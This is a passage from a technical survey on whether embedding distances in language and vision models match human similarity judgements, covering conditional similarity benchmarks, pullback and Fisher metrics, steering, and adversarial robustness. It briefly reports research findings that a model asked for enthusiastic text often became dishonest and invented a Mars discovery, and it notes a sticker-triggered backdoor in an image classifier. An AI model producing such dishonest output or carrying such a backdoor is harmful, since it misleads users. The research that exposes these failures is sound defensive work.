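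Another method groups the uses into senses first. In *LSCDiscovery* (2022), a Spanish benchmark, researchers drew 20 uses of each word from each period and linked them in a graph according to the annotators' judgements. They treated clusters of closely related uses as senses, and counted a word as changed if it gained or lost a cluster. This can reveal a new sense that is too rare to move the average much. With so few uses, though, a rare sense may appear in only one sample by chance, so they also set minimum frequencies.

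### One pair of sentences, two conditions

Ratings of whole sentences usually come without a stated context, and each person has to supply one. Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, describe the result as a weighted average. If two sentences have similarities sim₁, sim₂ and so on in different respects, a person's overall rating is

w₁ sim₁ + w₂ sim₂ + …,

with weights that add up to 1 and that nobody else can see. Take one sentence about a windsurfer and another about a surfer. People rated them 5 out of 5 for "the base of the object", since both ride a board, and 1 for "the way the object is propelled", since one uses wind and the other a wave. Someone who gives the board a weight of 0.8 would rate the pair 4.2 overall, and someone who gives it 0.3 would rate it 2.2, although they agree about both the board and the propulsion.

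Their task, conditional semantic textual similarity, is to judge how similar two texts are under a stated condition. The researchers paired captions of similar images and had one group of workers write two conditions for each pair, one that made the captions similar and one that made them dissimilar. Other workers then rated the similarity of each pair under each condition from 1 to 5. The collection has 18,908 ratings.

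Embeddings that did well on ordinary similarity failed almost completely on this task. The larger version of SimCSE had a rank correlation of 0.881 with human ratings on the standard benchmark, but 0.019 on the conditional one, even though it received the condition along with each sentence. The score is so close to zero because people rate each pair under two conditions, giving a high rating under one and a low rating under the other. A model that ignores the condition gives the pair the same similarity both times, so a measure of overall similarity is almost useless for predicting the ratings.

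Training on the new data raised SimCSE's correlation to 0.475 at best, when the model processed each sentence together with the condition. Embedding the condition separately and combining it with the sentence afterwards gave only 0.353, perhaps because the sentence's embedding had already lost the relevant details. GPT-4 reached 0.436 with instructions and four examples instead of training on the data.

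The ratings were part of the problem. Deshpande and colleagues had found substantial agreement between annotators on a sample of 100 examples. But Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the validation set in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity* and found discrepancies in 55% of cases. They traced these to mistakes in the original labels, poorly defined conditions and an unclear task. They got better results by turning the condition into a question, having a model answer it for each sentence, and training on the answers. For the delivery note, the question might be "What is the dose?", and the answers "15 mg" and "75 mg" would leave out everything that doesn't matter to the pharmacist.

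Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, used language models to correct both the conditions and the ratings in the training data. A model trained on the corrected data improved its rank correlation by 5.4%. Scores on corrected data aren't directly comparable with those from 2023, so it is hard to tell how much of any later progress comes from better models rather than better labels.

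*CASE* (2025) reports that embeddings from large language models consistently do better on this task than those from older BERT-style models. Its method embeds the condition together with each sentence, then subtracts the condition's embedding. Suppose the two combined embeddings are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the condition alone is (5, 0). The cosine between the first two is 0.92, mostly because they share the condition. Subtracting the condition's embedding leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

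### Images compared by lighting, pose or background

TPIPS, one of the metrics in the UniSlider comparison, applies the same idea to images. It takes two pictures and a phrase naming the aspect to compare. In *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026) trained it on odd-one-out judgements that people made separately for each aspect.

A language model wrote three variations of a description, and an image generator turned each into a picture. In the example the researchers gave the language model, all three pictures show a golden retriever in a park. The first differs from the others in pose (the dog is lying down rather than sitting), the second in lighting (overcast rather than sunny), and the third in background (the trees are autumnal rather than green). The odd one out therefore depends on which aspect is being compared. A metric that ignores the aspect picks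 the same picture every time, so it can be right about only one of the three aspects.

Another model checked which differences were visible in the finished pictures, and five people judged each aspect. The researchers discarded "can't tell" votes and dropped an aspect from the test set if at least three people had voted that way. The collection covers about 24,000 triplets and 257,000 combinations of triplet and aspect, with just over a million votes.

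In training, the similarity of two images determines how likely the third is to be the odd one out. For aspect c,

P(image 1 is odd) = exp(s₂₃/τ) / [exp(s₂₃/τ) + exp(s₁₃/τ) + exp(s₁₂/τ)],

where s₂₃ is the similarity of images 2 and 3 for that aspect and τ is the temperature. If s₂₃, s₁₃ and s₁₂ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the probabilities for images 1, 2 and 3 are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the similarities to bring the probabilities closer to the shares of votes.

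Wang and colleagues built one version that embeds one image at a time, along with the aspect, and another that processes both images at once. The table gives the percentage of people's votes that matched each metric's choice. In the second test, people chose which of two outputs from image-processing programs was closer to a reference image. None of these programs had supplied training data.

| Metric | Odd one out | Closer of two |
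|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 69.5 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| TPIPS, separate embeddings | 64.1 | 77.9 |
| TPIPS, images together | 64.7 | 79.3 |
| Agreement between two people | 67.5 | about 89 |

LPIPS and DreamSim can't take an aspect into account, so their low scores on the first test were expected. The two general-purpose models could, and they rated each pair of images from 0 to 10. They did better when given all three images at once, but the stronger version of TPIPS still scored higher than them on both tests.

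As in the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, a metric that picks the majority's choice can score higher than the rate at which two people agree. If four of five people choose the same image, the metric matches 0.8 of the votes, while two votes drawn at random (with replacement) match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. TPIPS could therefore improve by more than the 2.8-point gap on the first test.

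The metric also doesn't separate aspects completely. Given a picture of two ducks and the aspect "number of objects", it rated other pairs of ducks as more similar than pairs of other objects. It did rate a picture with a different number of ducks as much less similar. In the delivery note, this kind of error would make a change of address increase the distance slightly, even when the question was about the dose.

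As with a contrastive loss, training depends on just the differences between similarities, so the votes only partly determine the scale of the distances. People also judged overall similarity, but nobody directly compared the size of a change in lighting with that of a change in pose. A distance of 0.2 for lighting may look larger or smaller than the same distance for pose, so each aspect would need its own threshold.

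### Fitting a metric to one person

Two people can disagree even about the same aspect, and a metric trained on pooled votes matches neither exactly. In *CLPIPS*, Trinh, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) present what they call a personalised version of LPIPS. Twenty participants each wrote prompts for an image generator to try to recreate ten target pictures, making ten attempts per picture, and then ranked their attempts by similarity to the target. The researchers kept LPIPS's underlying network fixed and retrained only the weights that combine its features, using a DreamSim-style hinge loss with a margin of 0.03.

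With the new weights, LPIPS's rank correlation with people's rankings rose from 0.432 to 0.524. This shows that LPIPS can adapt to a task, but the researchers trained one set of weights for all 20 people. They acknowledge that they didn't test adaptation to individual users, or directly test whether the new weights work on unseen images. Testing personalisation would require fitting separate weights for each participant and checking whether they predict that participant's later rankings better than the shared weights do.

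### Text that rearranges a model's latent space

In all these studies someone states the context, but a language model's internal activations also change with any preceding text, whether or not anyone intended it as context. Park, Lee and colleagues tested how far this can go in *In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). They placed 16 familiar, unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a long list of words by moving from each word to a random neighbour on the grid, and gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. The model never saw the grid, so it could infer which words were neighbours only from the list.

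For each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations over its recent appearances and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the list grew longer, the plotted points came to form the shape of the grid. In a similar experiment with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. In a later layer they were on opposite sides, as they were on the researchers' ring.

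Park and colleagues measured the rearrangement by adding up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words, a sum called the Dirichlet energy. Suppose the list makes "apple" a neighbour of "car" and "car" a neighbour of "bird", and their activations lie at 0, 5 and 1 on a line. The energy is 5² + 4² = 41. If the activations move to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 2. The energy would be zero if all the words had the same activation, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the activations rescaled to a constant spread. The results were similar but noisier. In the main experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting a valid next word.

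Words that already had a strong order kept it when the context gave them a new one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order, the two main directions still showed the calendar order, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict the next day correctly from the new order. A distance calculated over all directions would probably still mostly reflect the calendar order, because the largest differences dominate it, even though the model's answers followed the prompt.

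The distance between two activations depends on the preceding text. Two words can be close after one document and far apart after another, and someone who controls the document can influence how far apart they are. A fair comparison would need to place both inputs after the same text.

### Whose sense of a word

A model and its users can interpret a context differently even when it is stated explicitly. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) compared how models and people interpret phrases such as "enthusiastic" and "witty". They measured how each phrase changed a model's writing, which may not match the definition the model would give.

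They first had the model write, say, an enthusiastic article. They then took the embedding of a plain prompt, without the word "enthusiastic", and calculated the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the article's probability fastest. They averaged the gradients over 100 prompts to get one vector per phrase. Two phrases whose vectors have a high cosine similarity should change the model's writing in similar ways.

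For each pair of qualities, three people judged whether they would expect a request for one to produce more of the other. The researchers counted an effect as expected or unexpected only if all three agreed. They then looked for pairs that were very similar by the model's vectors but unexpected to people, and for the reverse. To check the predictions, they had the model write with and without the phrase requesting the first quality, and GPT-4 judged which version had more of the second.

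Asking Llama 3 8B for an enthusiastic text produced a more dishonest one 97% of the time. One enthusiastic article reported that the James Webb telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, possibly a sign of life. When Mistral 7B edited its answers to be "witty", they became more "harassing" 78% of the time. Across the writing tasks, the side effects predicted from Llama's vectors appeared 80% of the time on average, compared with 48% for pairs that the researchers chose without the vectors and that people also considered unexpected.

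A judge guessing at random would pick each version about half the time, so 48% is close to chance and 80% is well above it. The comparison is relative, though, so a text can be more dishonest than the plain version and still be mostly accurate. Both models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may not show the same mismatches.

The method is also limited by cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions and so cannot capture asymmetric effects. In an example from Jones and colleagues, asking for "intelligent" text might always make it engaging, while asking for "engaging" text need not make it intelligent. Tversky had found the same kind of asymmetry in how people compare countries.

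These mismatches matter for any conditional distance whose context is given in words. If a developer asks a model whether two replies are equally "friendly", the distance will depend on what the model treats as friendly. The developer can find that out only by comparing the model's distances with people's judgements for that word.

### Choosing the context

It helps to state a context because a check without a stated one still relies on an implicit context from its training data. If that data consists of common similarity ratings, which mostly measure topic, an engineer who uses the check to compare medical instructions is treating a change of topic as more important than a change of dose, probably without knowing it. If the engineer instead states the context as a question, such as "Would the patient receive different treatment?", other people can see which changes are meant to count and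 test whether the distances match the answers.

If the context can be chosen freely, any two inputs can count as similar. The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that calling two things similar means little until someone says in what respect, since any two things have something in common. "The patient must take aspirin before surgery" and its negation are identical if the question is which drug they mention. For thousands of caption pairs in Deshpande and colleagues' dataset, workers wrote one condition that made the pair similar and another that made it dissimilar. The researchers had picked captions that were already somewhat alike, so the data don't prove that such conditions exist for any two sentences, but they show how easily the choice of condition can determine the result.

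The objection rules out choosing the context after seeing the inputs, but not choosing it beforehand. If a hospital fixes the question about treatment before it sees any edits and applies it to all of them, nobody can change the question to get a better result for a particular edit. The hospital can also test the question on edits whose effects it already knows. If the dose edit gets a small distance, either the question or the embedding is wrong.

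A check that uses several fixed contexts and flags an edit when any of the distances is too large would catch more kinds of change, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each of ten contexts flags 1% of harmless edits, the check could flag up to 10% of them.

A fixed context is also vulnerable to someone who can guess it. For photographs of road signs, the natural question is which sign the picture shows. Under that question, photographs of a stop sign with and without a small yellow sticker should be close to zero distance apart. But Goldblum and colleagues described a backdoor triggered by such a sticker. To detect it, the check would need another context in which stickers matter, and its designer would have to include that context without knowing the trigger.

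## What distance means inside a model not trained for similarity

Most of the embedding models discussed so far learned to compare inputs. An image generator instead learns to produce plausible pictures, and a language model learns to predict the next word. Both still compute vectors, and anyone can calculate the distance between two of them. At best, that distance reflects how much a change in the input affects the model's output, which may be quite different from how large the change seems to people.

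### Measuring a step by its effect on the output

A decoder is the part of a generative model that turns a latent vector z into an output f(z). Suppose z is a single number, zero or greater, and f(z) = z². Moving from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1, and moving from 1 to 2 changes it by 3. The two steps are equally long in latent space, but the second changes the output three times as much.

The pullback metric corrects for this by measuring every short step by what it does to the output. The decoder's Jacobian J is a table of derivatives, which shows how fast each output coordinate changes with each latent coordinate. A short step u changes the output by about Ju, and the squared length of that change is uᵀJᵀJu. The matrix

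G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

is the pullback metric. It plays the same role as the matrix for just-noticeable differences between colours, and the length of a path z(t) follows in the same way:

L = ∫ √(z′(t)ᵀ G(z(t)) z′(t)) dt,

where z′(t) is the path's velocity. The length of the shortest path between two points is their geodesic distance. For f(z) = z², J is 2z and G is 4z², so the path from 0 to 1 has length ∫2z dz = 1 and the path from 1 to 2 has length 3.

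With more output coordinates, geodesic distance usually differs from the straight-line distance between outputs. For example, the outputs of the decoder f(z) = (cos z, sin z) all lie on a circle of radius 1. Opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line, but their geodesic distance is π, because the path can only pass through points the decoder can produce.

### Distances that survive retraining

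Training usually doesn't determine the latent coordinates either. If every latent point z in the first example were relabelled as w = z² and the decoder became g(w) = w, the model would produce the same outputs. The points 0, 1 and 2 would move to 0, 1 and 4, so two equal straight-line steps would become steps of 1 and 3. The pullback lengths of these steps are 1 and 3 under both labellings.

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, prove that geodesic distances between latent points are identifiable, meaning that the data can determine them, even when the points' coordinates are not. Two models can fit the data equally well but use different latent coordinates. Corresponding latent paths in the two models still decode to the same path of outputs, and because length is measured along that output path, the geodesic distances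 are the same in both.

The proof assumes a smooth decoder that never maps two latent points to the same output, and a latent space that is closed and bounded. The output must also change at a nonzero rate in every latent direction (f(z) = z² fails this at z = 0), and all the candidate decoders must cover the same set of outputs. Straight-line latent distances are identifiable only if the outputs also form a surface with no intrinsic curvature, like a sheet of paper rolled up without stretching.

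To test the theorem, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. They did this on handwritten digits, using a decoder that met the theorem's conditions, and on photographs of celebrities, using a decoder that might map two points to the same output. For each pair, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 distances by their mean. Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances on both datasets, and the differences were far too large to be chance (t = −8.64 and −22.33). Geodesic distances take much more computation, since each one requires a search for the shortest path.

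A distance can be reproducible and still not match human perception. The pullback metric starts from a distance between outputs, which the researcher has to choose. If they choose the difference between pixels, 30 models could all assign the same large distance to dimming the lights, even if people see it as a small change. Syrota and colleagues argue that most data come with units of measurement that suggest a suitable choice. That helps more with laboratory readings than with photographs. To get human-like distances between photographs, a researcher would have to measure the short steps with something fitted to human judgements, such as LPIPS.

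### The causal inner product

A language model's last step compares a vector λ(x) for the text so far with a vector γ(y) for each possible next word, and gives word y a probability proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix A, and every text vector by the inverse of A's transpose, changes none of these probabilities. As in the recommender systems Steck and colleagues studied, training therefore can't favour one set of angles between vectors over another.

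Yao, Li and Liu (2026) generalize this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If a quantity changes when a model's parameters are rewritten in a way that leaves its function unchanged, that quantity is a property of the parameters, not of the function. Stretching the coordinates unevenly preserves straight lines and the number of dimensions but changes angles and lengths. Rotating and uniformly resizing them preserves angles, and only rotations, reflections and shifts preserve distances.

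How arbitrary a cosine is depends on where in the model one measures it. A transformer's attention mechanism matches tokens by multiplying vectors called queries and keys. In the standard design, one can stretch the queries in any way without changing the result if the keys shrink to compensate, so a cosine between two queries is arbitrary. This stretching does not affect the residual stream, the main vector that passes from layer to layer, so it gives no reason to distrust cosines measured there.

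Park, Choe and Veitch look for an inner product (a rule for calculating lengths and angles) that reflects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both changes. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of separable concepts perpendicular.

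To find one, they assume that a random word's value on one separable concept reveals little about its value on another. If someone draws a word from the vocabulary and it is French, that says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The formula they use is

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b,

where C is the covariance matrix of all the word vectors, which records how widely they spread in each direction. Suppose the spread has variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and the two are uncorrelated. If the direction from English to French is (2, 1) and the direction from male to female is (2, −1), their ordinary cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. The causal inner product is (2 × 2)/4 − (1 × 1)/1 = 0, so the concepts are perpendicular. Stretching the first coordinate by 3 would multiply both the 2 × 2 and the variance by 9, and the answer would stay the same.

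For proportional agreement, though, the most important choice is the scale along each concept's direction, and the formula doesn't fix it. In d dimensions, requiring separable concepts to be perpendicular still leaves d of these scales free. Park, Choe and Veitch say they have no principle for choosing them, and set them all to 1 for convenience. So their theory can support the claim that language and gender vary independently, but it can't be used to determine whether a change of language is larger than a change of gender.

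Even the right angles may be weak evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of and follow-up to this work, reports that the same perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, including where they should not. In high-dimensional spaces, even random directions are usually close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, a common size for language models, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 above or below zero.

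### Distance as a change in probabilities

One can also apply the pullback idea directly, treating the model's next-word probabilities as the output. The standard way to measure a small change in probabilities is the Fisher metric, which gives more weight to changes that are easier to detect from a sample of words. If each probability p_t changes by a small amount dp_t, the squared length of the change is the sum of dp_t²/p_t. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), Mabrok carries this back to the activation h from which the model computes the probabilities. The result is

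G(h) = Wᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W,

where the rows of W are the word vectors, p lists the probabilities, and diag(p) is a matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal.

Take a model with one activation coordinate and two possible next words, "give" and "withhold", whose word vectors are 1 and 0. The probability of "give" is then p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ), and G reduces to p(1 − p). Adding up √G along the way gives the length of a path:

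| Step in activation | Straight-line distance | Probability of "give" | Fisher length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.500 to 0.731 | 0.48 |
| 5 to 6 | 1 | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0.06 |

The first step is more than seven times as long as the second, because the second hardly changes what the model will write. If the activation had another coordinate that didn't affect the probabilities, a move of any size along it would have length zero. Using different coordinates to describe the same activations doesn't change these lengths, since the probabilities stay the same.

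The Fisher metric measures distance by how much the model's next-word probabilities change, which can differ greatly from how much a reader thinks the meaning has changed. A model could give almost the same probabilities after "Before surgery the patient must take" and "Before surgery the patient must not take", since a drug name can follow either. The distance would be small even though the instructions are opposite. After "The colour of the sky was", the most likely word might be "grey", and after "The color of the sky was" it might be "gray". That distance could be large, though most readers would see only a difference in spelling. Comparing probabilities over whole continuations would help with the first problem, but the second would remain.

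### Features as curves

The Fisher metric deals with outputs. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) sets out conditions under which the activations themselves would be laid out according to meaning. It defines a feature as a metric space, a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For years, the set could be 1900 to 1999 and the distance could be the number of years between two of them. For days of the year, the distance could be measured around a circle, so that 31 December is next to 1 January.

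They then make two assumptions about how a model represents the feature:

1. Each value z has its own direction φ(z), a vector of length 1. Different values have different directions, and φ(z) changes continuously with z.
2. For values that are close together, the cosine between their directions depends only on the distance d between them and falls as d grows. In symbols, cos = g(d²), where g is a smooth function with a negative slope at zero.

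The first assumption implies that the directions form a shape, called a manifold, whose points connect in the same way as the feature's values. A timeline becomes a curve and a yearly cycle becomes a loop, though either may bend. Bending can be useful to the model. A later linear layer can compute only linear functions of z when z is represented by a point on a straight line, but it can also compute quadratic functions when the model uses the curve (1, z, z²), suitably rescaled.

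The second assumption fixes lengths along the shape. For two vectors u and v of length 1, the squared distance between them is 2(1 − cos). A value is identical to itself, so g(0) = 1, and for small d the cosine is about 1 + g′(0)d². Substituting this gives

‖u − v‖² ≈ −2g′(0)d², so ‖u − v‖ ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d.

If we divide a path of length L through the feature's values into n short steps, the error in each step is at most proportional to (L/n)². The total error is therefore at most proportional to L²/n, which approaches zero as n grows. This proves the theorem that the path's length along the representation equals √(−2g′(0)) times its length in the feature. For example, if the cosine is 1 − 0.02d² for d near zero, the constant is √0.04 = 0.2, and a path of ten years has length 2 along the representation.

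This is proportional agreement for path lengths, and it needs both assumptions. If two values share a direction, no distance can separate them. If the direction jumps, there is no connected path to measure. If the cosine falls in proportion to d rather than d², the length of each of the n steps is proportional to √(L/n), so the total grows without limit as the steps get shorter. In practice, the most likely failure is that the cosine depends on where the values lie as well as how far apart they are. The curve then keeps the values in order but stretches some parts more than others.

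Modell and colleagues found this with calendar years. They took activations for the years 1900 to 1999 from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and isolated the part that represents the year. They estimated distance along the curve by linking each year's vector to its nearest neighbours and adding up the lengths of the links. Distances from 1900 put the years in almost perfect order, with rank correlations of 0.97 (Kendall) and over 0.99 (Spearman). But the distances were not proportional to the number of years, because recent years were farther apart.

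They then replaced each year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the distances fitted a straight line with a correlation of 0.99. On this scale, 1998 and 1999 are almost six times as far apart as 1900 and 1901. The two rank correlations are the same for both scales, so a test of order alone would not have shown the difference. The researchers tried the logarithm only after the simple scale had failed on the same data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

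The tests on dates and colours used a text embedding model from OpenAI instead of GPT-2. For days of the year, distances along the loop correlated at 0.97 with distances around the calendar. The cosine itself matched the calendar only for nearby dates, which is all the second assumption requires. Colour names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the evidence for proportional distances was weak. Both results appeared only after the researchers reduced the embeddings to the few directions in which they varied most. The discarded directions often showed clear structure too, so a distance over the whole embedding would have measured something else.

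All three tests compare a model with a calendar or a colour wheel, not with measured human judgements. Recent years are farther apart in GPT-2's activations, and people might well find them more distinct too, but no one tested this. For colour, there is evidence against such a match, because people's judgements of colour difference apparently aren't additive the way lengths along a path are. Modell and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could use distances that serve its computations but match no human understanding of the feature.

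### Moving activations along the curve

Unlike a change in output probabilities, the length of a curve through activations depends on the coordinates, so it would be informative if the two matched. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

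For every possible answer, they averaged the activations from one late layer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They did the same for the model's output probabilities, using the Hellinger distance

H(p, q) = (1/√2) ‖√p − √q‖,

where √p contains the square root of each probability. Adding up small Hellinger distances along a path gives a length proportional to the Fisher length. The path matters because H can't exceed 1. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one day gives almost the same H between Monday and Tuesday as between Monday and Thursday. The order of the days shows up only in the small probabilities it assigns to neighbouring days.

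The table gives the correlation between distances in activations and distances along the output curve. The last row uses the task in which Park, Lee and colleagues placed unrelated words on a grid, which here is five by five.

| Concept | Along the activation curve or surface | Straight line between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
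| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Words on a grid | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The highest correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used the known order of the letters and ages to fit the curves. On both curves, the distance between two ages therefore has to grow with the number of ages between them. Even if the steps between consecutive ages on each curve varied at random from half to one and a half times their average, distances among 100 ages would still have a correlation above 0.99. A similar test on a small model that predicts video frames gave a correlation of 0.99 for distances along the curve and 0.06 for straight-line distances. In that test, the researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so some agreement was already likely.

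Wurgaft and colleagues' interventions provide better evidence. They used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs to alter what it writes, usually by adding a fixed vector, such as a persona vector for a character trait. They replaced the activation for one answer with 50 points on the way to another, either in a straight line or along the fitted curve. Along the curve, the model's probability moved through the days in between, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. On average over the four concepts, the outputs' total deviation from the model's normal ones, summed over the path, was 2.8 times as large for straight lines as for curves.

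They also worked backwards from the output curve, searching for activations that would produce the outputs along it. For weekdays, the paths they found followed the activation curve with an R² of 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. The activation curve is therefore a better guide to the model's behaviour than a straight line, but the match is loose for some concepts.

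These experiments show that the distance between two activations can reflect how differently the model will answer, but a model can answer differently where people see little change. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a finding that people who get the weekday wrong most often name a neighbouring day. The model's probabilities follow the same pattern, which hints at a link to people. The concepts tested are also unusually simple, since each has a known order and is itself the answer to the question. The researchers have not yet tried the method on concepts such as sycophancy or refusal, where nobody knows the shape in advance.

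### Meaning that training removes

Activations that are arranged by meaning at one point in training may not stay that way. Theory predicts that long training on examples with one correct label each, and equally many examples per label, leads to neural collapse, in which all inputs with the same label end up at one point in the last layer and the points for different labels end up equally far apart. A classifier of photographs would then place cars as far from trucks as from dogs. A language model's training is similar in that each long passage of text usually has one correct label, its next word, because such a passage rarely occurs twice with different next words. Yet language models represent similarities of meaning.

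In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) found that both arrangements can occur, one after the other. Their simplest artificial language has 800 inputs, each made up of an identification number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape such as "small circle". The correct answer is one of eight labels, such as "red circle", and nothing in the labels shows that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

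The researchers compared the similarities between last-layer vectors with two ideal patterns. In the first, similarity equals the number of attributes that two inputs share (0, 1 or 2). In the second, it is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. After about 30 passes through the training data, the first pattern fitted well, and for some models the correlation was close to 1. By 10,000 passes that correlation had weakened and the second pattern fitted better, especially in the larger models. By then, a red circle is about as far from a red square as from a blue star. The model still gives the right answers, but its last-layer distances have lost most of their information about shared colour or shape.

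The semantic pattern rose and declined in the same way in two more complex languages that had simple grammars. In the one with nested phrases, narrow models kept more of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues also reproduced the change in a much simpler model that adds up word vectors and rescales the result to length 1, so the change doesn't depend on attention or on having many layers. Without the rescaling, the simple model reached the semantic pattern and kept it.

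It is uncertain how far this applies to real language models. The artificial models were trained on the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times, while developers usually train language models on mostly fresh text. In real text, short openings such as "The patient must" also recur with many different next words, so training directly favours placing similar contexts together. The collapse was generally strongest near the output, and semantic structure was often still visible in earlier layers. Anyone who has compared a model's distances with people's judgements would have to repeat the comparison after further training or when switching to another layer.

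## Telling a harmless variation from a manipulated input

A check for manipulated inputs can measure how far an input lies from a trusted original and flag large distances. Proportional agreement would make such a check reliable, but something weaker can be enough. Suppose that for every pair of inputs the check might meet,

a × h(x, y) ≤ d(x, y) ≤ b × h(x, y),

where h is the perceived change, d is the embedding distance, and a and b are fixed positive numbers. Proportional agreement is the special case in which a and b are equal.

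Suppose a = 0.5, b = 2 and a check flags any distance above 2. A perceived change of up to 1 has a distance of at most 2, so the check never flags it. A perceived change above 4 has a distance above 2, so the check always flags it. The check may or may not flag a perceived change between 1 and 4. For example, a perceived change of 2 could have any distance from 1 to 4. Changing the threshold moves the range of perceived changes for which the result is uncertain, but the upper end of that range is always b/a = 4 times the lower end.

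Suppose again that people judge the misspelling, the paraphrase and the reversal of the aspirin instruction to be changes of 1, 2 and 20. The paraphrase then has a distance of at most 4 and the reversal at least 10, so a threshold of 5 separates them. If people judged the reversal to be a change of only 6, its distance could be as low as 3, so no threshold would be guaranteed to separate them.

The bound can fail on either side. A model is excessively sensitive if its embedding moves far when people see little change (d > b × h), and excessively invariant if its embedding hardly moves when people see a large change (d < a × h). An attacker looks for pairs that break the bound, so a high correlation between d and h on ordinary pairs is weak evidence that a check is safe.

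### Excessive sensitivity

Adversarial examples are the best-known manipulated inputs. To make one, an attacker searches for a change to a photograph that makes a model favour a wrong label, while keeping every colour value within a small limit of the original. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises an elephant in the original picture but confidently labels the altered one a clock. A person might dismiss the alteration as an imaging fault.

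Developers can reduce the problem with adversarial training, which adds such images to the training data with their correct labels. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) compares 18 networks on small photographs. A standard network labelled 94.78% of ordinary photographs correctly, but 0% when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. One of the more robust networks labelled 71% correctly under the same attack.

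These figures count wrong labels and don't measure distances. If an embedding is near the boundary between two labels, a small move can change its label, so a wrong label alone doesn't prove that the upper bound has failed. A switch from one confident answer to another is better evidence, because it means the model's output has changed almost completely.

### Excessive invariance

The opposite failure attracted less attention until Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues published *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built a network that can be run backwards. Its last layer contains as many numbers as the image, but only 1,000 of them, one per label, determine the answer. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards to produce a picture.

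For example, suppose a network classifies two-pixel images. Its last layer contains the sum and the difference of the pixel values, and only the sum determines the label. Image A is (5, 1), with a sum of 6 and a difference of 4. Image B is (1, 3), with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. Combining A's sum with B's difference gives the image (2, 4). Its second pixel is brighter than its first by 2, as in B, but the network gives it the same label as A.

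With real photographs, the combined picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it the same probabilities for all 1,000 labels as it gave the first. If a check used those probabilities as its embedding, d would be zero while h was large, so the lower bound would fail for every positive a. A distance over the whole last layer would still separate the pictures, because that layer discards nothing. The network was about as accurate as a common network of moderate size, and Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordinary network that can't be run backwards. They attribute it partly to the usual training objective, which doesn't reward the use of further evidence once the network can predict the label.

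In colour science, "metamers" are lights that differ physically but look identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for neural networks. They started with random noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural photograph at a chosen stage of the network. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the result.

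Participants chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For all ten standard vision networks, participants' accuracy fell as the researchers matched later stages, and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of these pictures looked like noise, though the networks still gave them the original label. Two speech networks had the same weakness, and so did four vision networks trained without labels. Most of those four learned by a contrastive method like the one used for sentence embeddings.

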